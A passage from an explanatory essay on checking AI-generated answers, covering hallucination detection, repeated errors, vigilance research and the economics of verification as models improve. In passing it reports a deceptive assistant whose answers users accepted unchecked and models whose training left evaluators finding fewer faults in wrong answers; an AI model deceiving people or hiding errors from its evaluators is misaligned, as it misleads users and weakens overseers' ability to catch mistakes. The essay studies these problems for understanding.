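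For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims and asked the model about each one repeatedly. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-documented people, extracted 150 factual claims, and generated questions that each claim would answer. The model then answered each question three more times, and they scored each claim by how much the answers varied. This is too much work to do by hand. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) points out that even for one question, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers, and ten answers make 45 pairs. A reviewer can do a rough version by asking a short question three or four times in new chats and comparing the replies.

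### Errors that survive asking again

Semantic entropy measures disagreement, so a mistake the model makes every time scores zero, just like a well-established fact. Farquhar acknowledged this in the University of Oxford (2024) announcement of the work: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied repeated errors, where the original answer and 15 further samples all had the same meaning. Semantic entropy ranked a wrong answer above a right one 82% to 92% of the time when the errors varied, but only 36% to 54% of the time when they were repeated, which is no better than chance and sometimes worse. That is nearly true by definition, since the team selected the repeated errors for their lack of variation. More importantly, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones,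 so asking again catches a smaller share of a better model's mistakes. GPT-6.2 Astra's errors on Humanity's First Exam fit this pattern, as most of them were repeated.

The share of errors that repeat across runs depends on the model and the questions. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), a small Llama 3 model gave identical responses in all ten runs for about 12% of its hallucinations. Repeated errors are often specific to one model. Tan and colleagues report that the larger Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer. This is one reason to use a second model as a checker.

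Semantic entropy can also miss fabrications in long answers. Chakrabarti found that it was 28% to 34% lower on fabrications that directly followed another fabrication than on the first in a run, even though there were almost four times as many of the later ones. Once a false statement is in the text, the model continues from it, and the continuations tend to agree with each other. Asking about a later claim in a new chat, without the earlier text, should help because the model then has no false statement to build on.

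Rewording the question catches more than repeating it. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tried this with two small models, using paraphrases that added no hints, different instructions for how to answer, and different sampling settings. Of the questions that the models first got wrong, 62% received a right answer under at least one variation, 36% never did, and for the remaining 2% the model expressed uncertainty at some point. About ten paraphrases were enough to sort most errors reliably. (Kim and colleagues call the persistent errors "confabulations", while Farquhar and colleagues use that word for errors that vary.)

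But for a typical question in the 62%, where rewording could produce the right answer, only about one paraphrase in six to eight did. Someone who asked ten times and took the most common answer could easily end up with a wrong one. Rewording can show that an answer is unstable, but the reviewer then has to find the right answer some other way.

Kim and colleagues also tested the instruction "If uncertain, say: I don't know", which takes almost no effort to add. When they included it among the variations, the share of errors that the model always stated confidently fell from 36% to 4%, and the share for which it expressed uncertainty at least once rose from 2% to 32%. The figures cover only questions that the models got wrong, so they don't show how many right answers the instruction would replace with "I don't know".

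A reviewer can check a calculation by applying the reply's method to a case with an obvious answer. If all 1,000 people are ill, every positive result is right, so the answer must be 100%. A method that wrongly applies the 9% false-positive rate to everyone gives 900/(900 + 90), or 91%. If nobody is ill, the answer must be 0%, but a method that simply repeats the test's detection rate still gives 90%. Changing the numbers this way can catch errors that rewording the question misses, because a model may make the same mistake each time and give 9.1% again. It is better to do the check by hand, because the model might switch to a correct method for the easy case. The reviewer has to understand the method well enough to reuse it, but doesn't need to know the right answer to the original question.

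### Solving the problem independently

Working out an answer without the model's help can expose mistakes that the model repeats every time, and is one of the few ways to find omissions. A doctor who lists what a discharge summary should contain before opening the draft can see what is missing. The order matters because the radiologists and nurses in the earlier experiments made worse judgments after seeing misleading advice. MIDAS similarly recommends that researchers write down their own position, or their first impression of a paper under review, before consulting a model.

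The check depends on the reviewer's own skill. Most of the gynaecologists in Gigerenzer's study would have confirmed the 90% reply, because they made the same mistake. If the two answers differ, the reviewer still has to find out which is wrong. In the physics test with GPT-6 Astra, several disagreements came from errors in the human solutions. Comparing the two solutions step by step to find where they diverge is more useful than accepting the answer from the more trusted source.

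A reviewer who solves the whole problem again loses most of the time the model saved. For some problems, such as the bat and the ball, the reviewer can instead put the answer back into the question, which is easier than finding it. This does not work for a legal opinion or a summary, but there the reviewer can independently work through the part on which the decision depends and use quicker checks for the rest.

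### Running code and tests

Running a program shows what it does, which is stronger evidence than an explanation of what it should do. A test runs the program on an input and compares the output with the expected result. It catches a failure on that input but gives no direct evidence about others, which is how wrong programs got past the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Testing well means choosing inputs likely to cause trouble, such as an empty list, a duplicate entry or the largest value allowed.

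Code can also check answers that are not about software. One researcher observed by Visani Scozzi and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a worked example of a formula, then recalculated the example's values in a programming environment. For the disease test, a short program could simulate 1,000 people and count how many of those who test positive are ill. The result would usually fall within six percentage points of 9.2%, which is enough to rule out 90%. It would not expose the 9.1% reply, because even with a million simulated people, the result would vary between runs by about as much as the difference between 9.1% and 9.2%. If the model that gave the answer also wrote the simulation, it might repeat the error there.

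METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has found that AI-written code can pass a project's automated tests and still be unfit to merge, meaning that the project's maintainers would not add it. Such code is a nearly correct answer because it works, but maintainers may reject it for being hard to read, duplicating something the project already has or making later changes difficult.

Cognition, which makes AI coding tools, built *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) around this distinction. The benchmark grades AI-written changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. In Anthropic's comparison the following month, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 49.1%. This suggests that maintainers still have plenty to do after the tests have run, though the score doesn't show how many of the rejected changes would have passed ordinary tests.

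### Formal proof

A formal proof can cover every input its statement describes, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone tried. The author writes the statement and each step of the argument in a precise language. A program called a proof checker then verifies that every step follows from the definitions and earlier steps, so nobody has to judge whether the argument sounds convincing.

Until recently, formal verification took too much work to be practical for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with its partner Theorem. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it found.

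The proof checker checks whether these proofs are valid, so a reviewer can skip the steps but must still read the statement being proved and decide whether it is the one they need. For example, the proofs for a library for RISC-V chips show that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They don't cover multithreaded programs or larger inputs, and a program without memory errors can still calculate the wrong result.

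A proof checker would also accept a proof that 9/(9 + 90) equals 1/11, or 9.1%, because the arithmetic is correct. The mistake in the disease test came earlier, when someone translated "healthy people who test positive" into 90 instead of 89.1. To find it, a person must understand both the question and the formal statement, and few people outside mathematics and computer science can read such statements. Most of what people ask AI for, such as a summary or advice about a contract, has no agreed formal statement to prove.

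### What people do

Few people run tests on an AI answer. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), from Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. They asked an open question about whether, why and how respondents checked AI results. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer, 669 (75%) said they checked at least sometimes. That is about 45% of the full sample, which also included people who didn't use generative AI.

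| What people wrote about checking | Share of the 890 |
|---|---|
| They check at least sometimes | 75% |
| They always check | 13% |
| They check rarely or never | 24% |
| They compare the answer with other sources | 25% |
| They check if the result looks suspicious | 11% |

The lower figures are minimums because people answered in their own words, and someone who wrote only "yes" may also compare sources. People who check only when a result looks suspicious rely on reading for sense to decide when to do any other check, and Kelley and colleagues warn that they may skip checking when the errors are hard to see. Others didn't check because they trusted the AI or used it only for unimportant things. One wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step".

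These are self-reports, and people may overstate a habit they think they should have. "Checking" could also mean anything from glancing over a reply to reading the original study. Visani Scozzi and colleagues came closer to observing the behaviour. The 16 researchers they studied thought aloud while spending half an hour on a task they had already planned. The participants learned only afterwards that the study was about verification, and the team then interviewed them.

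Nine of the 16 researchers said they did not trust language models but used them anyway because they were useful. Six put off checking until they needed the information for a paper, thesis or other piece of work. Researchers who knew the subject noticed small discrepancies and followed them up, while those new to it often accepted what they read, although they had less chance of spotting an error unaided. One looked up a quotation, found it accurate, and did not check the next two. Another asked three times for sources in a field with little earlier research and received invented references in proper academic format.

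The study had sixteen participants, most of them doctoral students and most using GPT-4o, so it cannot show how common any of this is. It also recorded only what participants said aloud. They could explain a deliberate decision to check or not to check, but they did not mention most of their quick decisions to move on without checking.

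## Why checking is mentally demanding and attention fades

Someone who knows how to check an answer may still lack the energy or patience to do it. Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, divides the verification burden into three parts in her essay *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), republished by the Kansas Press Association from The Conversation. The cognitive part is the effort of deciding what to check, how to check it and when to stop. The time part grows with each error found, because correcting it starts another round of checking. The motivational part is that checking may only confirm that nothing was wrong, whereas writing produces visible progress.

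Feigh cites a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Information Systems for the term, which also appears in the subtitle of *AI Debt*. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Michael Hallsworth applies it to the strain of supervising a system that a person no longer trusts but whose flaws are hard to see. He mentions a Boston Consulting Group study of 1,488 workers, in which researchers claimed to have identified "AI brain fry".

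Much of the research that explains why checking is demanding predates chatbots. It comes from control rooms, memory tests and searches of X-ray-like images, and not all of it applies equally well to AI text.

### Responsibility without control

In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), David Woods imagined a computer consultant of the kind engineers were then trying to build. The user supplies data, and the machine proposes a solution that the user can accept or, in principle, has the authority to override. The user is also responsible for the outcome. Woods argued that in practice users risk a double bind. Some will reject everything the machine proposes, perhaps by finding reasons to call it unreliable. Others will stop deciding for themselves, because the consequences of wrongly overriding the machine would be too serious. People who refer a problem to a human specialist avoid this, since they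 usually hand over the authority and the responsibility together.

A chatbot's user has more options than Woods's user did, such as asking a follow-up question or rewriting one paragraph, but still has to find the paragraph that needs rewriting. Woods quotes a 1984 account of circuit designers whose software would finish a layout except for five unconnected wires. The engineer who had to connect them did not know why the program had placed the parts where it did, and had to rethink the problem from the beginning. Programmers who take over AI-written code that almost works are in much the same position.

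Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described a related problem in factories and power plants. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator, which usually includes watching the machine. Yet the company installed the machine because it does the job better than the operator, so Bainbridge asked whose decision should count when the two disagree. She concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

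That conclusion is too strong for most AI text. Bainbridge was writing about computers that make decisions faster than anyone can follow, in plants that keep running while the operator thinks. A reviewer can usually put a document aside and come back to it, and some answers are much easier to check than to produce. Her proposed remedy applies better to AI text. She wrote that if a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even if these are less efficient. Kirchner and colleagues found the same trade-off four decades later, when their model trained to give easy-to-check answers solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correct answers.

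Checking a computer's work can make the overall result worse. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance fell when operators had a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

### Remembering what one has written

The author of a report usually knows where its figures came from and which passages were difficult, but a reviewer who receives the finished draft doesn't. Psychologists have studied part of this difference as the generation effect, the tendency to remember material better after producing it than after reading it. In a typical experiment, some participants read a list of words while others complete the words from hints, and then everyone takes a memory test.

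Feigh cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies for the claim that people remember what they produce "far better" than what they only read. The size of the advantage depends on the test. *Does text generation improve learning from expository text?* reports that this meta-analysis, by Bertsch and colleagues, found an advantage of 0.32 standard deviations when people recalled the material without help and 0.55 when they had cues. At 0.55, the average person who produced the material would outscore about 71% of those who read it. McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues' review of 310 experiments, *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint*, found bigger advantages, from 0.78 for unaided recall to 1.09 for recognition.

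A third meta-analysis, by Schindler and Richter, covered whole texts, which are closer to a reviewer's work than word lists. It found a generation advantage of 0.60 for unaided recall and 0.27 for recall with cues. It found no advantage on other tests, such as choosing an answer or verifying a statement, though only five results came from these tests. Verifying a statement is the test most like checking, so the generation effect supports Feigh's argument less strongly than "far better" suggests. All these studies also measured what people remembered, not how many errors they caught.

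Bainbridge describes how plant operators keep a running picture of the process in mind. This picture consists of predictions and decisions that will be useful later, rather than raw readings, and it takes time to build. Operators who controlled a process by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone with 30 seconds to approve a 20-page draft doesn't have time to build such a picture.

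### No obvious place to stop

People generally know when something they are making is good enough, as Feigh points out, but checking has no comparable stopping point. If a reviewer finds no error, the answer may be correct or the reviewer may have missed something. Suppose that 10% of answers contain an error and that each reading has a 20% chance of catching it. After one reading that turns up nothing, the chance that the answer is wrong is still 8.2%. After five such readings it is 3.5% if each reading is independent, but probably higher in practice, because a reviewer is likely to overlook the same thing twice.

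In many kinds of search, people stop when the results no longer seem worth the effort. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) uses the example of picking blueberries. A picker who wants the most fruit per hour should leave a bush once it yields less than the average for the field, and people in a laboratory version of the task behave roughly this way. The picker loses little by leaving some berries behind, but a radiologist who followed the same rule might abandon a scan with cancer in it because other scans seemed more rewarding. A reviewer checking a pile of AI-written documents has the same reason to move on early, since a mostly correct document may go on for pages without an error.

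A reviewer who finds one error still has to check for others. Radiologists are less likely to report an abnormality when they have already found another one, a pattern known as satisfaction of search. The name comes from an early theory that they stop looking after the first, but later work showed that this explains only some cases. The first finding can also use up attention or direct it towards similar things. In one study Wolfe describes, 24 radiologists searched chest scans for small white nodules, and 20 failed to report a picture of a gorilla that the researchers had inserted. A reviewer who has just corrected a wrong date may similarly look for more wrong dates and fail to notice that a section is missing.

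### Errors that seldom occur

People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for targets in pictures somewhat like those airport baggage screeners inspect. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) repeated the experiment but let half of the participants press a key to reverse their previous answer. The participants were twenty young adults, who looked for a tool, such as a hammer, among toys, fruit, clothes and birds.

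| Pictures with a tool | Tools missed, no corrections | False alarms, no corrections | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 10% |

False alarms fell along with detections. For the group without corrections, d′ works out to about 3.7 in all three rows, so these people remained equally good at telling pictures with a tool from pictures without one, but they became less willing to say that a tool was there. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) also reports that detections and false alarms typically both fall when targets are rare.

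This habit is partly sensible. The rule from signal detection theory implies that an ideal reviewer also demands stronger signs of trouble when wrong answers are rare. Although people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, they miss fewer in total. At Fleck and Mitroff's rates, searchers would miss 50 tools in 1,000 pictures when half contain one, and about 6 when 2% do. The habit becomes dangerous when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as with tumours and bombs.

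Fleck and Mitroff concluded that their participants had often seen the tool but answered too quickly, since most of the extra misses disappeared when people could correct themselves. They doubted that radiologists would be affected in the same way, because a radiologist spends 30 to 90 seconds on an image and their participants spent less than three. But *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a later study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which readers missed 30% of cancers during ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and only 12% of the same cancers in a set where it was common. Hasty key presses therefore cannot be the whole explanation. When targets are rare, searchers also inspect less of a picture before deciding that it contains no target, according to research cited in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*. The title of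 another study offers a further explanation, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

One kind of error can be rare even when errors overall are common. A lawyer may find something to correct in every AI draft but almost never see a citation to an overruled case. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an airport-security game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

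The miss rates in these image experiments don't transfer to text, because a hammer is recognisable at a glance, while a false claim may look true however long someone reads it. But the effect is still a reason to worry about relying on detection rates from chatbot experiments, where wrong answers were common. If people also miss a larger share of errors in text when errors are rare, reviewers who see fewer errors at work will catch a smaller share of them than the participants did.

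Planting errors makes them less rare, but the evidence that this helps people catch them is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including pairing searchers and forcing slower responses. The only one that raised detection of rare targets inserted bursts of pictures in which targets were common and told people whether they had been right, but it also raised false alarms. A breast-screening study, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, reports in its subtitle that inserting test cases was no more sensitive than having two people read each image. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers that errors have been planted might avoid that problem.

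### When the system is usually right

Unlike a baggage screener, who has to inspect each picture and give an answer, a control-room operator may sit for hours with nothing to answer. Psychologists call the ability to stay alert then vigilance. Citing studies from around 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She added that operators won't monitor a machine effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Some plants made operators write readings in a log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

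The effect of a good track record seems more relevant to reviewing a document than the half-hour limit, which doesn't apply directly because reviewing is more active than watching a dial. Feigh cites a 2008 study of automated decision-making systems in which people grew less vigilant when the automation usually performed well. The video experiment suggests the same for generative AI, since people who were used to a helpful assistant often accepted a deceptive one's answers without looking.

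It is reasonable to check a reliable source less often, but a reviewer who stops checking will not notice if the source becomes less reliable. Bainbridge therefore suspected that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, might need the most investment in operator training, but few employers would think to spend more on training because a product had improved.

### Deciding whether a check is worth it

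Many people don't try to check an AI's answer. In 2023 Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people often decide whether to check by weighing the effort against the benefit they expect. If so, overreliance can be a reasonable response to checks that take too much effort, rather than a sign of laziness or blind trust.

A simple version of the account says that checking is worthwhile when

p × q × (L − r) > c,

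where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, q is the chance that the check would reveal it, L is the loss from using a wrong answer, r is the cost of fixing it, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose that 5% of answers are wrong, the check catches 60% of them, and each wrong answer used causes two hours of trouble. If fixing an error took no time, a check would be worth up to 3.6 minutes. If fixing it takes 40 minutes, the check is worth only 2.4 minutes, so a reviewer with a three-minute check should skip it.

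The effort of repair matters because finding an error creates work. Feigh cites research on AI-generated suggestions in which people were less likely to correct a mistake they had identified when correcting it took more effort. The formula also implies that someone who expects a long repair has less reason to look for the mistake, although the experiment did not show this.

The reviewer estimates all five quantities, and the loss includes only what the reviewer stands to lose. If a wrong figure in a memo will waste a client's afternoon but only briefly embarrass the memo's author, the author may sensibly skip a check that the client would have wanted. The estimate of p can also be badly off. Feigh reports that people tend to regard an AI as either capable or incapable, which leads them to apply one error rate to every task.

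The account fits several results from studies of chatbot use. Participants caught more errors when Shaw and Nave paid them for right answers and told them how they had done, and some people Kelley and colleagues surveyed skipped checks on unimportant matters. If the account is right, an explanation will reduce overreliance only if it makes the answer easier to check. Consistent with this, one study Feigh cites found that seeing an AI's reasoning helped people catch mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones.

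But the effort of checking doesn't fully explain why people accept wrong answers. The tempting answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle takes seconds to test, yet even Shaw and Nave's paid participants usually followed wrong answers to such puzzles. In the film quiz, declining to answer took no effort and avoided any loss, but people who saw the AI's wrong advice seldom declined. They seem to have misjudged the chance that the AI was wrong, and making answers easier to check would do little for people who see no reason to check them.

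### From producing to verifying

The 319 knowledge workers whom Lee and colleagues surveyed in 2025 said that generative AI was moving their critical thinking at work from producing material to verifying it. Feigh calls this a skill swap and compares the new job to supervising an extraordinarily fast and polished intern. People who excel at producing material may not be good at this kind of supervision.

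The survey records what workers believe about their own thinking, which may differ from what they do. Experienced software developers in one trial thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower, so self-reports in this area deserve some suspicion. *Do Employees Double-Check AI?* (Chang-Chien, Shen and Perdana, 2026) describes an experiment that would measure the behaviour directly. Employees, some of them under time pressure, would work on a literature review containing fabricated citations and misleading conclusions while the system logged what they verified.

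The swap may also erode the expertise that checking requires. Woods asked in 1985 how the user of a machine expert would acquire or keep enough skill to recognise its mistakes, since people learn such skills by doing the work. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Tate and Yang (2026), in *Like drinking from a firehose*, describe how an office could lose such skills sooner. If the strain of reviewing AI output drives expert reviewers to resign, junior colleagues who trust the AI more may replace them and approve its work quickly. This is a warning rather than a measured trend, but the mammogram experiment supports part of it, because wrong suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists more often than very experienced ones.

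## How the cost of checking changes as models improve

A better model makes fewer mistakes, but its users don't necessarily have less checking to do. People who say the verification burden is rising may mean that each error takes more work to find, that people spend more hours checking in total, that checking takes up a larger share of the working day, or that it requires more skill. A better model can increase some of these while others stay the same or fall.

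### The cost of catching one error

Let p be the error rate, d the detection rate, c the cost of checking one answer, and L the loss from an error that gets through. A check catches pd errors on average, so the cost per error caught is

c/(pd),

and the reviewer misses p(1 − d) errors per answer. Checking pays when

pdL > c,

which is the previous section's rule without the cost of repairs.

Suppose a reviewer spends five minutes on each of 1,000 answers from a weaker model, then does the same for a stronger one. In this invented example, the reviewer catches a smaller share of the stronger model's errors because it makes fewer of them, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

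| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 20% | 2% |
| Detection rate | 80% | 60% |
| Errors caught | 160 | 12 |
| Errors missed | 40 | 8 |
| Total checking time | 83 hours | 83 hours |
| Checking time per error caught | 31 minutes | 417 minutes |

Checking takes the same total hours, but each caught error takes 13 times as much work. The people who rely on the answers are still better off with the stronger model, unless each of its remaining errors does more than five times as much harm as one of the weaker model's.

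The bottom row also shows how much time a missed error must waste for a check to be worthwhile. The threshold is 31 minutes for the weaker model and almost seven hours for the stronger one. A long checking time per error caught can therefore be a reason to check less.

False alarms also make up a larger share of flagged answers when the model is stronger. If the reviewer wrongly flags 5% of right answers, 160 of the 200 answers flagged from the weaker model are wrong, compared with only 12 of 61 from the stronger model. The reviewer has fewer flagged answers to follow up from the stronger model, but about four out of five of them are right.

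A sensible reviewer would also spend less time on a more accurate model's answers. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how much less. He assumes that the chance of finding an error within V minutes, if there is one, is

1 − e^(−V/κ),

where κ is the average time it takes to find. In his example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes, and a missed error costs 600 minutes. Checking then pays only if the error rate is above 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%. Above that threshold, the best checking time is κ × ln(p/0.85%). That gives 15.8 minutes per answer at an error rate of 20% and 4.3 minutes at 2%, or 263 and 72 hours per 1,000 answers. The reviewer misses about 8.5 errors per 1,000 in both cases. A better model therefore makes the work "faster, not cleaner", until it is accurate enough that nobody needs to check it.

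The number of missed errors is constant under the assumed detection curve, but Lijo found that it drifts under other curves. The result also assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate. In his example, if the true error rate is above 8.5%, someone who thinks a model is ten times as accurate as it is saves about 12 minutes per task but causes a net loss of 33 minutes once the extra errors are counted.

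Lijo tested overtrust in an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which could look up nine figures in each financial brief. The drafts had an error rate of 30%. When the reviewer was told the rate was 3%, it looked up seven fewer figures on average than when it was told the true rate, and it missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none. The prompt stated the costs of checking and of missed errors, so the test doesn't show what people would do.

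### What makes the total rise

Even if the time to check each answer stays the same or falls, total checking time can still rise if people request more answers. If drafts become so easy to produce that people request 10,000 answers instead of 1,000, the stronger model's reviewer needs 833 hours and misses 80 errors, twice as many as with the weaker model. The software researcher Martin Monperrus, whose rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker", describes this problem in academic publishing, where AI can generate a paper in minutes that takes reviewers hours to assess.

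Length has a similar effect. If a report makes 50 independent claims, each 99% reliable, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39%.

Making each claim 99.9% reliable cuts this to 5%. But if people respond by asking for reports with 500 claims, the chance returns to 39%, and the reviewer has ten times as many claims to check. Real errors tend to cluster, as Chakrabarti found in long answers. At the same error rate per claim, fewer reports would therefore contain an error, but some would contain several.

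People also give better models harder work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models' work with that of experienced professionals in 44 occupations. The models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and did steadily worse on longer ones. Someone who gives a better model longer tasks may therefore lose some of the gain in accuracy, and each answer also takes longer to check.

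Higher stakes justify more careful checks. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) gives the rule that the extra cost of a better check should not exceed the number of extra errors it catches multiplied by the loss from each. Suppose 2% of answers are wrong and a more careful reading raises the share of errors caught from 60% to 80%. The more careful reading is then worth up to 29 extra seconds per answer if a missed error wastes two hours, and up to 24 extra minutes if it wastes 100 hours.

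### The share of the day and the skill required

GDPval also shows how checking can take up a larger share of working time as the work itself gets faster. Its 220 published tasks took professionals an average of 404 minutes each by their own estimates, and reviewing a model's version took 109 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5 produced drafts 90 times faster than a professional, but graders preferred its version only 39% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues considered a professional who reviews one draft and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole task from scratch. That approach was only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI.

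The table applies their calculation to the professional's own time. The two lower rows are hypothetical better models.

| Share of drafts accepted | Professional's time per task | Part of it spent reviewing |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (GPT-4o) | 463 minutes | 24% |
| 39% (GPT-5) | 355 minutes | 31% |
| 80% | 190 minutes | 57% |
| 100% | 109 minutes | 100% |

With GPT-4o, the professional would have been better off working alone. As the models improve, the time per task falls by three-quarters, and reviewing grows from a quarter of the work to all of it. If an employer fills a 40-hour week with such tasks, reviewing time rises from about 12 hours with GPT-5 to 23 hours with the 80% model. The professional finishes nearly twice as many tasks but might reasonably say the burden has grown.

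These figures probably overstate the work involved. The graders were comparing drafts with each other, which may take longer than checking one. A draft that loses the comparison can also be usable, and other professionals who rated GPT-5's losing drafts most often called them "acceptable but subpar". Lijo calculates that the speedup with GPT-5 is between 1.12 and 3.56 times, depending on how much repair the rejected drafts need. Even the upper figure is far below 90, because someone still spends 109 minutes reviewing every draft.

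Most of the evidence that checking takes more skill comes from AI checkers. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), these checkers rejected a much smaller share of wrong answers when a stronger model had written them. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong models built a consistent, well-structured solution on an early mistake. *Hard2Verify* (2025) compared three checkers on difficult mathematics and found that the weakest, Claude Sonnet 4, could not identify errors in the stronger models' solutions. People may do better or worse than these systems, but the pattern resembles what Wen and colleagues saw in human evaluators, who found fewer faults once training had removed the obvious ones from the model's answers. This is another reason to expect checkers to catch a smaller share of errors as models make fewer of them.

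### Generation gets cheaper faster than checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that human capacity to check will become the main limit on economic growth from AI. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate. The cost of verifying it is

w × t/S,

where w is the expert's wage, t is the time it takes for the truth about the outcome to emerge, and S is the expert's experience. A compiler error shows up in milliseconds, while a bad venture capital investment may take years to reveal itself. Experience lets an expert judge sooner, but it also raises the wage. An expert with four times the experience and eight times the wage would cost twice as much per check.

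A company can safely hand a task to AI only if automating it costs less than a worker and the company is willing to pay for checking the output. Catalini and colleagues point out that early products such as chatbots and image generators succeeded where people could check the output in seconds. When a task is cheap to automate but too expensive to check, they expect many companies to use AI anyway, because the company gets the savings and other people bear much of the risk. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that Catalini describes the result as "technical debt accumulating behind the scenes".

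Checking an AI's output can cost far more than generating it. *VEX-Bench* (2026) measured the cost of generating misinformation articles and having an AI agent fact-check them. The cheapest generators produced an article for about 0.1 cents, and checking it cost more than 20 cents. Misinformation is a difficult case because an article written to deceive takes more investigation than an honest summary. However, the comparison leaves out a human checker's wages, which would raise the cost of checking.

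Generation is getting cheaper faster than human checking, so the argument is right about that. But this difference is an assumption built into the model's two cost formulas, and the total cost can fall even as the ratio of checking cost to generation cost grows. If drafting a report falls from ten hours to one minute and checking it still takes one hour, checking goes from a tenth of the drafting time to 60 times the drafting time, while the total falls from 11 hours to about one.

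How much a company should be willing to spend on a check also depends on the error rate. In the simple model this amount is pdL, so as an AI becomes more accurate, checking some tasks is no longer worth the money because errors are rarer. Catalini and colleagues' equations include a version of this, in which companies spend less on verification when their systems are better aligned with what people want.

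It is more worrying when the company, like the memo's author in the previous section, bears only part of the loss. Suppose customers and the company together lose 1,000 minutes to a missed error, and the company bears 100 of them. With the stronger model's figures, a five-minute check saves an average of 12 minutes in total, but only 1.2 minutes for the company. Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend strict liability and mandatory insurance, which would make companies bear more of the harm they cause.

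### The verification-value paradox in law

Yuvaraj (2025) applies a similar argument to lawyers in *The Verification-Value Paradox*. He argues that any efficiency gain from AI will be met by "a correspondingly greater imperative to manually verify" its output, so the net value to lawyers (the time and money saved minus the cost of verification) will often be negligible. A lawyer's duty not to mislead the court leaves little room to skip verification. In a commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he calls the paradox a hypothesis and explains that greater trust in AI makes its mistakes more costly to clients and checking more important.

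Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* illustrates the cost of checking with an AI that replaces ten hours of legal research and produces 25 citations. Confirming that every case exists and supports the claim could take eight hours (about 19 minutes per citation) or more. These numbers are hypothetical, and Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique from a practitioner's standpoint, objects that Yuvaraj has no time measurements either. The critique adds that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and expert reports, and that editing a decent draft is faster than writing one. A commenter replied that an invented case can take a long time to rule out, because the lawyer has to search for something that doesn't exist, and that lawyers also have to look for what the AI left out.

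The comparison should count only the checking that a lawyer would not otherwise have done. A lawyer researching by hand would also have read the 25 cases, as part of the original ten hours. AI saves little in that example mainly because most of the work was reading, which the lawyer still has to do.

Yuvaraj's argument is strongest where a lawyer must check everything regardless of the error rate. A better model then saves time on drafting and corrections, but none on checking. Courts enforce this rule with sanctions, and *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers now check AI-written briefs because sanctions make skipping the check more expensive than doing it. Checking therefore limits the gain from a better model, but the gain would disappear only if checking time grew as fast as the savings, and neither Yuvaraj's reasoning nor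 any measurement cited here establishes that.

### When less checking is enough

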